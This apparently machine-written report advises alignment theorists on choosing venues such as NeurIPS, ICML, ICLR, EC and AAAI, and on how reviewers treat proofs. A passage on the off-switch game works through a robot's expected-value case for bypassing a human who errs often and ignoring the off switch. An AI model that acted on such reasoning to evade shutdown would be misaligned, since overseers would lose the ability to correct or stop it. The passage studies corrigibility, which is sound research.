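The organisers set a high bar for significance and originality in the last two types. Nobody can change a paper's type after submission, so if authors choose the wrong one, reviewers will judge the paper by the wrong criteria. Authors also can't submit a paper under two types, because NeurIPS rejects such duplicates without review.

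### What reviewers of theory papers are told

Under the guidelines, "a theory paper shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments". A new algorithm in a theory paper doesn't have to outperform existing methods. Authors who include experiments can use them to explore their formal results and don't need the largest datasets.

The rest of the guidance is more demanding and puts correctness first. Reviewers needn't verify every line, but NeurIPS expects them to examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results. That is hard to do without reading the proofs, yet the handbook lets reviewers skip supplementary material. A theorist whose central argument is in an appendix should therefore outline it well in the main text, which reviewers are also supposed to reward when they assess clarity.

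Reviewers weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. Linear social choice has few norms so far, so papers on it probably have to defend their assumptions at more length than papers on a standard optimisation problem. The originality criterion is more helpful to them because it includes combining tools from other disciplines. In 2020, one NeurIPS reviewer complained that *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Noothigattu and colleagues, followed a standard pattern of analysis. Noothigattu and colleagues could now answer that applying this kind of analysis to a machine learning method is a recognised form of originality.

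However, the criteria for the overall score are the same for every type of paper. On the form in the NeurIPS handbook, a 5 (accept) requires "good-to-excellent evaluation" and a 6 (strong accept) requires "exceptionally strong evaluation". A reviewer could count proofs as evaluation, but the form doesn't specify whether they should. A reviewer who takes the wording literally could give a theorem top marks for quality and still hesitate to give the paper an overall score above 4.

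As a safeguard, NeurIPS requires reviewers to select the paper's type on the form to confirm that they have read the guidance for it. This confirmation is weak, since a reviewer can select "Theory" without reading the guidance. NeurIPS also asks area chairs to consider whether reviewers are adapting to the paper's type.

### How papers reach their reviewers

NeurIPS doesn't appear to match reviewers or area chairs to papers by contribution type. According to *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026), the organisers would try to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. They also planned forums where area chairs could agree on standards for their part of the field before the submission deadline. Reviewers bid on papers and report any that fall outside their expertise.

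The subject area may therefore matter as much as the type. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 topics, including theory but not game theory, social choice or alignment. A paper on voting axioms for RLHF could reasonably go under theory, language models, decision-making or the socio-technical aspects of AI.

If the conference assigns papers by these topics, each choice has a drawback. An area chair for theory should be comfortable with proofs but may work on optimisation and know nothing about the Borda count. An area chair for language models will know RLHF but probably handles mostly experimental papers. The language model chairs could also agree in the forums that papers in their area should normally include a trained model, which would make that choice worse for theorists.

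### Where an impossibility theorem would go

Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule using only majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality. A paper built around such a result could go under Theory or Negative Results. The organisers' closest example is *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues on the impossibility of satisfying several fairness criteria at once. NeurIPS puts it under Negative Results, although it relies heavily on theory.

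That category has some advantages for theorists, because proofs alone can be enough and a paper doesn't have to offer a way around the problem. But the result must contradict a widely held belief. As an example of a result that falls short, the guidelines give a proof that a linear classifier can't separate a nonlinear boundary, which is rigorous, clear and important but unsurprising.

Anyone who knows Arrow's theorem could raise the same objection to a theorem showing that RLHF can't satisfy all of Arrow's requirements. The Pareto result is a better candidate, because the standard fit satisfies Pareto optimality when every response has its own score. But it wouldn't contradict anything believed by a reviewer who has never considered whether reward models respect unanimous preferences.

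Theory is therefore the safer choice for most impossibility theorems, because it doesn't have the higher bar and is the only category whose guidance explicitly protects papers without experiments. Some reviewers may remember the Kleinberg example and think such a paper is in the wrong category, but they are supposed to judge it by the type its authors chose.

### Where a new aggregation rule would go

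LCPO, the rule that Ge and colleagues designed to satisfy both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, would fit Theory. Under General, reviewers are asked whether a paper addresses a difficult task better than earlier work, so they could reasonably want a comparison with Bradley-Terry on real data. The main risk under Theory is that a reviewer might see little novelty in combining Copeland scores with a Pareto constraint, unless the authors explain why linear rewards make the combination difficult.

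It can also be unclear where to submit a paper that introduces a new axiom or measure. *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2011 paper by Dwork and colleagues, is one of the organisers' examples. It defines individual fairness and gives an algorithm for improving it. NeurIPS acknowledges that the paper could go under General or Theory but recommends the separate Evaluations & Datasets track, because the main contribution is a new fairness metric. By the same reasoning, a paper whose main contribution was a new measure of how well a reward represents minorities might belong there.

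This is hard to reconcile with the Theory guidelines, which count a new mathematical definition as a significant contribution. The organisers may be distinguishing definitions used to measure systems from those used to prove theorems. An author who wants to keep a paper in the main track should make clear that the theorems are the main contribution.

The Use-Inspired category suits a rule designed for a real organisation, such as the kidney exchange that motivated the 2020 paper. It suits the payment rule for fine-tuning less well, unless the paper includes real examples of providers that have trouble with customers misreporting their preferences, because reviewers are told that a use case "should not be artificially constructed" to make a method interesting.

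The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines require strong support for every claim in a Concept & Feasibility paper and contrast these papers with workshop submissions, whose ideas may be only partly supported. The type may therefore be a poor fit for untested proposals, such as the position paper's plan to have juries rank responses. An April version of the NeurIPS handbook was less strict, describing the type as a high-risk idea "with preliminary results".

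### Where a theorem with a small language-model test would go

A Theory paper can include experiments. The organisers' examples of the type include the 2018 neural tangent kernel paper, which connects neural network training to an older family of methods and has some illustrative experiments.

The choice between Theory and General depends on which of a paper's claims need the experiment. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* would fit Theory, since its main result is a convergence proof and it states that showing its method to be better was not a goal. *Distributional Preference Learning* would fit General. Its theorem describes what standard training does, but its claim that the new method reduces vulnerability to jailbreaks rests entirely on an experiment.

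If the second paper were submitted under Theory, reviewers would still have to judge whether that claim was correct. They might also focus on the theorem and decide it was too close to earlier work on the Borda count. Under General, reviewers would give the experiments more weight, but they would also have better grounds to request experiments that train a chatbot or use the original data.

### Instructions at ICML and ICLR

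ICML has no contribution types for its main track. In its 2026 instructions, ICML asks whether "theoretical analysis or experimental results" support a paper's claims, so proofs can be enough. For theoretical results, it also tells reviewers to consider whether the proofs are correct and the assumptions reasonable, and to judge soundness separately from impact. Removing restrictive assumptions from earlier theory can count as originality, so Hollender and Kraiczy's extension of the Pareto violation from linear to polynomial rewards would have a good claim to it.

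ICML doesn't tell reviewers that papers without experiments are acceptable, though, and its overall rating scale is similar to NeurIPS's. The scale uses limited evaluation as its example of a weakness that lowers a paper to a weak accept, and it includes weak evaluation among the reasons for rejection.

ICLR's reviewer guide applies the same test of correctness and rigor to all results, "whether theoretical or empirical". A paper can be significant without beating the best existing method if it contributes new knowledge of value to the community. Reviewers should also keep an open mind about papers that might interest others at ICLR more than themselves. The written rules of all three conferences therefore allow papers that contain only theorems, but NeurIPS has the clearest rule for authors to cite if a reviewer marks them down for having no experiments.

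Labelling a paper as theory doesn't guarantee that someone will check the mathematics. In *ICML 2026 Submission Experience*, lumliolum (2026) describes a mainly theoretical paper submitted under the theory subject area. All four reviewers initially gave it 3, a weak reject. Two raised their scores to 4 after the authors replied, but ICML rejected the paper. The two who raised their scores had confidence scores of 3 and 2, which on ICML's form mean that they hadn't checked the mathematics carefully. The only reviewer with a confidence of 5, which implies a careful check, stayed at 3. The paper was about probabilistic methods rather than alignment, and the scores don't show whether reviewers objected to missing experiments.

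### Whether theory papers should need experiments

A search found no published complaint from an alignment theorist about a particular demand for experiments. The best evidence that such demands are a problem comes from the NeurIPS organisers, whose handbook mentions "unreasonable requests for additional experiments" as something area chairs should tell authors not to focus on. This shows that the organisers know of the problem, but not how common it is or whether it affects theorists more than other authors.

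Theorists argue that an experiment often can't test what they have proved. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound on distortion, for instance, applies even to methods nobody has invented, so testing three methods on a dataset would add almost nothing to it. Small experiments can also contribute little to a paper, like the favourite-colour test in *Jackpot!*, which mainly confirmed the algebra.

A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, but only data can show whether those assumptions hold. For example, researchers could measure how evenly real comparisons cover the directions in Hollender and Kraiczy's guarantee, or how close fine-tuning comes to the ideal model that the payment rule assumes.

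More mathematics could show how much a small departure from these conditions matters, but not how large the departure is in practice or how often a possible failure occurs. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward can overrule a unanimous preference, and a later experiment found that this happened to about 2% of unanimous preferences in one real dataset. A developer deciding whether to change methods would want to know that figure, although it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

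This is a good reason for somebody to do the experiment, but a weaker one for requiring it before the theorem can be published. Different researchers published the proof and the measurement two years apart, and the second paper could build on the first because a conference had accepted the first without experiments. Reviewers have a stronger case for requiring experiments when authors also recommend that developers change what they do.

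Theorists do have one good reason to run small computations before submitting, which is to catch mistakes. Ge and colleagues' main proof used incorrect weights, and the early mechanism design paper contained a false theorem. Both errors were still there when the papers were published or publicly released. Calculating six scores would have exposed the first, and a search through small examples could have exposed the second. Neither check needs a language model, so both would require far fewer resources than the experiments reviewers tend to request.

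NeurIPS also asks reviewers who suggest an experiment to explain what question it would answer, and to remember that authors may lack the computing power for a large one. This helps separate reasonable requests from habitual ones. Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem, for example, gives reviewers a reason to ask whether real comparisons cover all directions equally. A reviewer who asks for a test to be repeated on a larger model needs some reason to think that size matters.

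The initial meta-review gives area chairs a way to enforce this. NeurIPS's announcement gives a request for an irrelevant additional experiment as an example of a concern that an area chair could leave off the list of critical issues. Authors don't have to worry about concerns that aren't on the list, and the organisers describe the meta-review as effectively a promise. But an area chair who wants to accept a paper against the unanimous view of its reviewers must write a justification as thorough as a full review, so accepting a theory paper takes considerable effort if every reviewer insists on experiments.

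### Acceptance rates by type and subject

NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of its 2026 decisions by contribution type. The October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026), posted on 8 November, covers grants, tutorials and invited speakers but not review statistics.

If acceptance rates by type are published, they will need careful interpretation. Authors chose their own types, so a higher rate for Theory could mean that the guidelines worked or that the papers were better. The types are also new, so there is no earlier rate to compare against. Comparing acceptance rates in the theory subject area before and after the change would be more informative.

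A search found no official acceptance rates by subject area at any of the three conferences. Third-party sites can't provide reliable rates for NeurIPS because most rejected papers aren't public. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* covers 5,526 submissions, of which 5,275 were accepted. That would be an acceptance rate of 95%, but the actual rate was 24.52%. The 251 rejected papers it covers are about 1.5% of the papers that NeurIPS didn't accept.

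Comparing subjects in such data would be misleading. Suppose NeurIPS accepts 25% of theory papers and 15% of papers on another subject. If 1.5% of rejected authors in each subject make their papers public, the apparent acceptance rates are about 95.7% for theory and 92.2% for the other subject. If 3% of rejected theorists do so instead, theory's apparent rate falls to about 91.7%, slightly below the other subject's, even though its actual rate is much higher.

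The labels are unreliable too. Paper Copilot counts "Large Language Models" (201 papers) and "LLM" (137 papers) as separate keywords. A paper on voting axioms could appear under alignment, RLHF, social choice or none of them.

Of the three conferences, ICLR is the only one where outsiders could calculate a meaningful acceptance rate for theory, since its rejected and withdrawn papers are public. Xu and colleagues have used this record to show that acceptance varies by topic among papers with similar scores, but that finding doesn't give an overall rate for theory. Anyone calculating one would have to decide whether to count withdrawn papers. In ICLR's 2026 figures, counting them lowers the overall acceptance rate from about 39% to about 28%. If theorists withdraw more or less often than other authors after poor reviews, that choice could change how theory compares with other subjects.

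## Publishing at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation

The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) is the main computer science venue for game theory and mechanism design. SIGecom, an ACM special interest group, has sponsored it since 1999. EC reviewers probably need less persuading than NeurIPS reviewers that voting axioms are worth studying, but a theorist might wonder whether EC accepts papers with experiments on language models.

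*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combined a theorem about representation with surveys of 200 people and many calls to GPT-4. The team presented it at EC in New Haven in July 2024. Co-authors Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira also worked on the axioms paper that received a spotlight at NeurIPS that year.

### Choosing statements that represent everyone

Most voting rules need a fixed list of options. This is a problem for open-ended questions, such as how far a chatbot should adapt to its user, because the best answer may be one that nobody has proposed. Fish and colleagues instead collect people's opinions in their own words and produce a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the group.

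They first assume that a language model can answer two kinds of query perfectly:

- A discriminative query asks how a particular person would rate a particular statement.
- A generative query takes a group and a number r. It asks for the statement, out of all possible statements, whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure is then:

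1. Use a generative query to find the statement with the best possible 20th-highest rating, and add it to the slate.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 people who would rate it highest.
3. Set those 20 people aside and repeat with everyone else until there are five statements.

For a smaller example, suppose four people rate three rules for chatbots from 0 to 6, and the slate has room for two:

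| Person | A: never store personal data | B: let users choose what to store | C: use all available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each statement should represent two people, so the second-highest rating matters. It is 5 for A and 4 for both B and C, so A goes on the slate and represents persons 1 and 2. The lower rating from the remaining two people is 0 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so C also goes on the slate. B has the highest average rating but isn't chosen, because the aim is to represent different opinions, not to find a compromise.

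The procedure satisfies balanced justified representation, an axiom that Fish and colleagues introduce. The axiom requires that people can be divided equally among the statements without ignoring any large group with a shared view. A group is ignored if it is big enough to deserve a statement (20 people out of 100 here) and there is a statement that all its members would rate at or above a certain level, but every member rates their assigned statement below that level.

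The proof is a short argument by contradiction. Suppose the procedure ignored such a group. Just before it set aside the group's first member, the whole group was still present, so the generative query could have returned the statement they all like. The statement it did return must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating at least as good. The 20 people set aside with that statement, including the first member, all rated it at or above the level in question, which contradicts the assumption that the group was ignored.

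The equal division matters because an older axiom, justified representation, permits lopsided slates. If two of three people approve only of A and A′, and the third approves only of B and B′, the slate A, B, B′ satisfies the older axiom, even though two thirds of the people approve of only one third of the slate. It violates the new axiom because someone who approves only of A and A′ would have to be assigned to B or B′.

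### How many people a query must cover

The prompt for a generative query must describe everyone the query covers, which becomes impractical for a large population. Fish and colleagues prove that smaller queries can't always replace one that covers everyone. With 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee even the older axiom if each generative query covers at most 16 people, however many queries it uses. Queries covering 20 people are enough in principle, but the number needed can grow exponentially. With 10,000 people and ten statements, a procedure could need more than 10³⁵ queries if each covers at most 1,250 people.

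These worst cases are artificial. For every small group, they include a separate statement that only its members like, so a query about a small group returns that statement and misses the widely popular ones. Real opinions are presumably more orderly. If they are, random samples suffice, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the total population.

The sample can still be large. In an example from Fish and colleagues, opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position. For five statements and a failure probability of one in a million, their formula gives about 12,000 people, times an unspecified constant. The result shows that the method could scale to a country, but not that a sample small enough to fit in one prompt would suffice.

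### How well GPT-4 answered the queries

The theorem applies only if the language model answers the queries well, so the paper also tests the queries. A single prompt worked poorly for the generative query. GPT-4's statements depended on details such as the order in which the prompt described people, changed too little with r, and became bland when the group was large.

Fish and colleagues generated several candidate statements from different subsets of people and used discriminative queries to choose among them. They compared four sources of candidates in 50 trials, each time drawing 40 people at random and looking for a statement that at least 20 of them would rate highly. Prompts based on six people with similar views did best, but they produced the best of the four candidates in only about a third of trials, which supports combining the sources. All the ratings in this test were GPT-4's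 predictions, so the test can't detect statements that the model wrongly expects people to like. The discriminative queries alone cost about $500.

A later version of the paper, which uses GPT-4o, compares the predictions with real ratings. In a survey about abortion, 100 people rated five statements on a scale from 0 to 6. The model predicted each rating from the person's written opinions and their other four ratings. Its average error was 0.93 points. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It did almost as well (83.3%) when both ratings were of the same statement, so it wasn't just learning which statements were popular.

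### The two pilots

The first pilot was about chatbot personalisation, and a grant from OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme supported the work. In November 2023, 100 US residents considered three example scenarios, answered four questions in their own words and rated six sample statements. The procedure used their answers to produce five proposed rules for chatbots, each with a justification and an example. The main concerns were privacy, user control and truthfulness.

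A new group of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that best matched the ratings. Asked how well their statement captured their opinion, 75 said "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". An ignored group of 20 would all have to be among the 25 who didn't answer "perfectly", and a single statement would have to suit all 20 better. Fish and colleagues consider that unlikely but can't rule it out.

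The figure of 93% is hard to interpret on its own, because five agreeable statements might have pleased most people however the researchers had produced them. The later pilot, on abortion, is more informative because it includes a baseline slate:

| Result among 100 new participants | Generated slate | Baseline slate |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
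| "Exceptionally" represented (6) | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" represented (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" represented (below 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group that a statement from the other slate would serve better | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who all rate one statement from the other slate at some level and their own assigned statement below that level. A group would need 20 members to violate the axiom, so both slates passed this check. The generated slate did only slightly better on every measure, so most of the high ratings can't be credited to the procedure, at least on a subject like abortion, where the opinions are familiar.

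GPT-4o came out two months before the conference, so the EC reviewers most likely read the chatbot pilot and not this comparison. Their reviews aren't public, and it's unclear how much the surveys counted in the paper's favour. The acceptance shows that EC will publish a paper with substantial empirical work.

### How EC reviews papers

EC's *Call for Papers* (EC, 2026) lists 25 topics, including social choice, mechanism design, laboratory and field experiments, and the economic aspects of large language models. Alignment isn't among them, but a paper on voting axioms for RLHF clearly fits the list. At NeurIPS, its author would have to submit it under a broader heading, such as theory.

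The main text can be up to 18 single-column pages in 10-point type, and the appendix can be any length. As at NeurIPS, reviewers can decide whether to read the appendix. However, the EC organisers require the main text and appendix together to contain everything an expert needs to "fully verify the central claims". They encourage authors to submit any code and data but don't ask for experiments. The review criteria are significance, originality, relation to earlier research, technical quality and exposition.

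Authors used to have more say over the standards that reviewers applied. EC 2025's *Call for Contributions* required them to choose one of four tracks: Theory, Applied Modeling, Empirics or AI. The organisers advised them to pick the community whose standards they wanted reviewers to apply. A paper like *Generative Social Choice* could have fitted at least three of the tracks. In 2026, EC dropped this choice and used an algorithm to assign each paper to one of 13 track chairs. NeurIPS introduced its contribution types the same year.

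EC authors still have some influence over who reviews their paper, because they name other venues where they might submit it. The algorithm uses these venues to find reviewers who work to similar standards. Authors who name theoretical computer science conferences should therefore get reviewers who are used to long proofs, while those who name machine learning conferences might get reviewers who expect experiments.

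Two members of the senior committee handle each paper, which gets at least two reviews in the first round and at least one more if it advances. EC 2024's programme committee had members from economics departments, business schools, computer science departments and industry. One was Alexandros Hollender, who later co-wrote the ICLR paper on polynomial rewards and Pareto optimality. A theorist who submits to EC therefore has a reasonable chance of being reviewed by someone who has proved similar results, though perhaps also by an economist unfamiliar with reward models.

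Authors have less room to reply to reviewers than at machine learning conferences. In 2026, only second-round papers got a reply period, which lasted four days. Authors could answer specific questions and correct factual errors, but the organisers considered it inappropriate to dispute reviewers' subjective judgements or promise changes. Authors therefore couldn't persuade a reviewer by adding an experiment, as is possible at ICLR, or by arguing that the subject matters, but they also didn't have to run new experiments in a hurry.

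A search found no acceptance figures for EC, so it's unclear whether a mainly theoretical paper on alignment is more likely to be accepted there than at NeurIPS or ICML.

### Publishing only an abstract

The paper by Fish and colleagues takes up only page 985 of the EC proceedings because EC lets authors publish an accepted paper as a one-page abstract with a link to the full text. Reviewers judge the complete paper either way, and in 2026 authors didn't state which format they preferred until after acceptance.

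The option to publish only a one-page abstract exists because some journals won't consider results that have already appeared in conference proceedings, which matters particularly to economists, who publish mainly in journals. The option is also popular. dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists the first several papers in both *25th ACM-EC 2024* (2024) and *26th ACM-EC 2025* (2025) as one page each.

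According to Procaccia's publication list, *Working Papers*, *Generative Social Choice* appeared as a 52-page paper in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2026. The journal is a leading one in computer science rather than economics. His list also includes EC abstracts from 2023 that led to papers in *Management Science* and *Operations Research*. *Generative Social Choice* appeared in the journal almost two years after the conference. An author who wants to influence how companies train models may not want to wait that long for the formal version, though a preprint can circulate in the meantime.

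EC also offers to forward its reviews to a journal. In 2026, the partner journals included *Econometrica*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and *Social Choice and Welfare*. At the Econometric Society's journals, the editor handling the paper can consult the EC reviewers. The journals don't promise to accept the paper, but the organisers expect a quicker decision. These arrangements suggest that economics editors consider EC's reviews worth reading. The machine learning conferences' rules described so far include nothing similar.

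Cost may be another reason to choose the abstract, which is free to publish. Since January 2026, authors whose institutions don't take part in the ACM's open-access scheme have had to pay a fee to publish a full paper, unless they get a waiver.

### Deadlines and simultaneous submission

EC's 2026 timetable overlapped with ICML's and ended close to the NeurIPS deadline:

| Date in 2026 | Stage at EC |
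|---|---|
| 2 February | Abstracts due |
| 9 February | Papers due |
| 26 March | First-round decisions |
| 21–25 April | Second-round reviews and authors' replies |
| 18 May | Final decisions |
| 6–10 July | Conference in Rome |

ICML's deadline is usually around the end of January, and its reviewing continues into spring. EC doesn't accept papers under review at another archival conference, so an author has to choose between the two each winter. The NeurIPS deadline is usually in May. An author whose paper is rejected in EC's first round has several weeks to revise it for NeurIPS, but a rejection in mid-May may come too late. Authors with weak second-round reviews in April would have to decide whether to withdraw from EC or risk missing NeurIPS.

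The rules are looser for journals. Since 2025, authors have been able to submit a paper to EC while a journal is considering it, as long as the journal hasn't accepted it or asked for revisions by EC's deadline. They should then publish only the abstract at EC. The abstract still counts as conference publication for other purposes, so they can't later submit the same paper to NeurIPS, ICML or another archival conference.

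### Work on language models at EC in 2025 and 2026

EC's calls for papers in both years include language models as a topic, and EC 2026's *Main Technical Program* has a session called "LLMs & Economics of AI I". EC 2026 also accepted Manning, Zhu and Horton's *Automated Social Science*, whose subtitle describes language models as "Scientist and Subjects". This suggests that the paper is about using models to do social science rather than making them follow people's preferences.

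Two EC 2026 papers on Procaccia's list, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* and *The Structure of Bridging*, seem closer to *Generative Social Choice*. Judging by their titles, both concern agreement among people with different views. *Alternates, Assemble!*, from EC 2025, is about choosing substitute members for citizens' assemblies.

EC's workshops are also open to theorists who work on AI. Dominik Peters (2026) announced the third Workshop on New Directions in Social Choice, held alongside EC in Rome, and listed the intersection with AI among its topics. *Easy Peasy at EC*, another 2026 workshop, was for unusually elegant proofs. It had no published proceedings and allowed authors to submit the same work to a conference, so an elegant counterexample about reward models could have been submitted there first.

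SIGecom's newsletter, *SIGecom Exchanges*, is due to publish Halpern and colleagues' survey of alignment and social choice. The survey could introduce RLHF to readers who know voting theory but not language models.

### Expert reviewers or readers who train models

Fish and colleagues don't explain why they chose EC, and a search found no statement by any alignment theorist comparing it with the machine learning conferences, so the next best evidence is where theorists publish. Procaccia regularly publishes at EC, yet the five conference papers from 2024 to 2026 on his publication list with "alignment" or "RLHF" in the title all appeared at NeurIPS or ICML.

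*Generative Social Choice* appeared at EC, but its sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), appeared at ICML. The sequel extends the framework to statements of different lengths, proves new guarantees, and tests a system called PROSE. ICML chose it for a talk, a distinction that Procaccia reports went to 0.9% of submissions. A machine learning committee therefore valued the same mixture of theorems and experiments that had succeeded at EC.

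The audience most likely explains these choices. Many people who train language models go to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and a warning about reward models is most useful to them. EC seems to be growing in another direction. *EC 2026 Call for Papers* (2026), an announcement to operations researchers, who study problems such as logistics and pricing, mentions "a growing OR presence in the EC community". That makes EC attractive to someone with a payment rule for fine-tuning, like the one Sun and colleagues designed, because specialists in pricing could judge whether a company might use it. It is less helpful to someone who wants developers to stop using Bradley-Terry fitting.

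EC reviewers' expertise could also make them harder to impress with a new application of an established mechanism. But it should help a paper whose main contribution is a difficult proof, which a NeurIPS reviewer might not check.

Theorists can reach both audiences by publishing a paper at NeurIPS first and then presenting it to economists at EC. EC 2026 invited posters on papers that had appeared at other conferences since 2025, and its plenary session "Highlights Beyond EC" takes nominations of work published elsewhere. The reverse order doesn't work for the NeurIPS main track, which excludes papers already published at EC, even as one-page abstracts.

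## Publishing at AAAI and IJCAI, and a count across venues

AAAI and IJCAI also compete with EC and the machine learning conferences for papers on alignment theory. AAAI is the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and IJCAI is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which began in 1969. Both cover all of AI, from robotics to game theory.

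### Earlier papers on morality, off switches and cooperation

Decision theory and game theory are general tools, so a better algorithm for one kind of planning problem can be used in many applications. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that moral decisions have no such general theory, so developers might have to write separate rules for each application. Simply maximising total benefit would not be an adequate general rule, because it could justify killing a healthy patient for organs that would save two others, which most people consider immoral.

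The paper outlines two ways forward. Researchers could extend game theory to represent moral reasoning directly, or they could collect people's judgements about particular cases and train a model to predict them. The second approach resembles reward modelling, and it too requires deciding what to do when the people judging disagree. The paper describes possible routes to a general theory but does not yet offer one. AAAI published it in its Senior Member Blue Sky track.

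*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies the narrower question of whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and can either act at once, bypassing the human; shut itself down, which is worth zero; or wait and let the human decide. The human knows how much the action is worth.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. If the human always decides correctly, the choices compare as follows:

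| Robot's choice | Action is good (70%) | Action is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 3 more than acting because the human blocks the action when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working, even though nobody ordered it to.

The result assumes that the robot is uncertain and that the human is reasonably rational. If the human in the example makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth 5 and is still better than acting. At 40%, waiting is worth 3, and the robot does better by ignoring the human. The break-even point is 30%, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95% confident would wait only for a human who errs less than 5% of the time, so an overconfident robot is a problem even if its goals are right.

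*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model using the Harsanyi transformation, a standard way to handle players who don't know all the rules of their game. An imaginary player called Nature first draws the value of the action from a known distribution, and only the human sees the result. This makes the uncertainty part of the game, so the usual methods for finding equilibria apply.

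*The Off-Switch Game* mentions adding a second human as one possible extension. If the two people disagree about an action, the robot needs a rule for combining their verdicts, which makes the off switch a social choice problem. The paper is usually cited as an IJCAI 2017 publication, but a search didn't find the conference's own record of it, so neither the venue nor the track is confirmed.

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) propose a research agenda on how highly advanced AI agents could cooperate. They expect interactions between AI systems to become more frequent and more consequential. They argue that game theory provides the tools for studying these interactions, but that AI agents differ in some ways from the players it usually describes.

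One difference is that a program may be able to read another program's code. Take a game in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Ordinary players each do better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. A player who switched to a program that always defects would now get 1 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which it isn't for ordinary players.

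An index of AAAI papers lists *Foundations of Cooperative AI* under Senior Member Presentation. Both AAAI papers were therefore research agendas by established researchers in tracks for senior members, so they don't show how AAAI's ordinary reviewers treat theorems. Conitzer later led the position paper on social choice at ICML, whose position track offers a similar outlet without requiring seniority.

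### Theory in AAAI's main track

AAAI's call for its 2027 conference lists theoretical work first among the contributions it accepts. Reviewers judge the "theoretical and/or empirical soundness" of the claims, along with significance, novelty, relevance and clarity. The organisers cite detailed proofs as one way to make results reproducible. They prefer papers that open new areas of research or interest more than one part of AI over papers that make small advances within one part. A paper that applies voting theory to reward models can reasonably claim to do both.

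Game theory also has an established place at AAAI, whose 2026 proceedings include a separate volume for "Game Theory and Economic Paradigms" (AAAI, 2026).

AAAI's review process is less favourable to a paper that needs explaining. Main-track papers get two human reviews in the first phase, and authors can't reply if their paper is rejected at that point. In 2020, a NeurIPS reviewer raised the score of *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* from 4 to 6 after reading the authors' reply. At AAAI, two early reviews like that reviewer's original one could have led to rejection before the authors had a chance to reply.

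AAAI also adds a review written by an AI system. This review contains no rating or recommendation, and people still make every decision. Human reviewers can see it only after submitting their own. It might catch errors like the incorrect weights in Ge and colleagues' main proof, though AAAI doesn't promise that it will check proofs.

Authors have seven pages for the main text, two fewer than at NeurIPS, so a long proof is even more likely to end up in the supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read.

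### The AAAI track on alignment

AAAI introduced a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 conference and has kept it since. Its topics include modelling diverse preferences and deciding how systems should behave when people's values conflict. For 2027, authors can choose from 22 keywords, up from 12 the year before. The new keywords include pluralistic alignment and multi-agent systems. Corrigibility, the subject of the off-switch model, was already on the list. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has co-chaired the track for both years.

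The subject matter suits theorists better than the criteria do. For 2026, AAAI (2025) listed four:

- relevance to AI alignment
- engagement with existing alignment research
- a new method, or a new perspective or analysis
- enough evaluation to prove that the approach helps in achieving or understanding alignment

A theorem can easily meet the first three criteria. On the fourth, an author could argue that a proof is a way of understanding alignment, but machine learning reviewers usually associate "evaluation" with experiments.

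For 2027, AAAI (2026) added a fifth review criterion, "empirical and infrastructural contribution". Reviewers now ask whether a paper provides a rigorous measurement, study, dataset, benchmark or tool, none of which a theorem provides. AAAI doesn't explain how much each criterion counts, so a paper could perhaps do badly on the fifth and still be accepted. NeurIPS moved in the opposite direction in the same year, telling reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments.

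The main call for papers also describes the alignment track, in terms more encouraging to theorists. It lists technical correctness, coverage of related work and relevance as reviewing criteria, and it invites work on economic incentives and on coordinating conflicting values.

Papers can't move between the two tracks, so authors have to choose one before submitting. The main track looks safer for a paper that consists mainly of theorems, since its criteria explicitly mention theory. The alignment track may have the advantage of letting all authors reply to their reviews, since its 2027 timetable, unlike the 2026 one, has no date for early rejections.

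A search found no submission or acceptance figures for the alignment track in any year. AAAI plans to announce its 2027 decisions on 30 November 2026, so nobody yet knows how reviewers are applying the new criterion.

AAAI's deadlines, in late July for the main track and late August for the alignment track, fall while NeurIPS is still reviewing, so an author can't have the same paper under review at both. A paper that ICML or EC rejects in spring can go to AAAI in summer, and one that AAAI rejects in November can go to ICML or IJCAI in January.

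### Talks by new faculty

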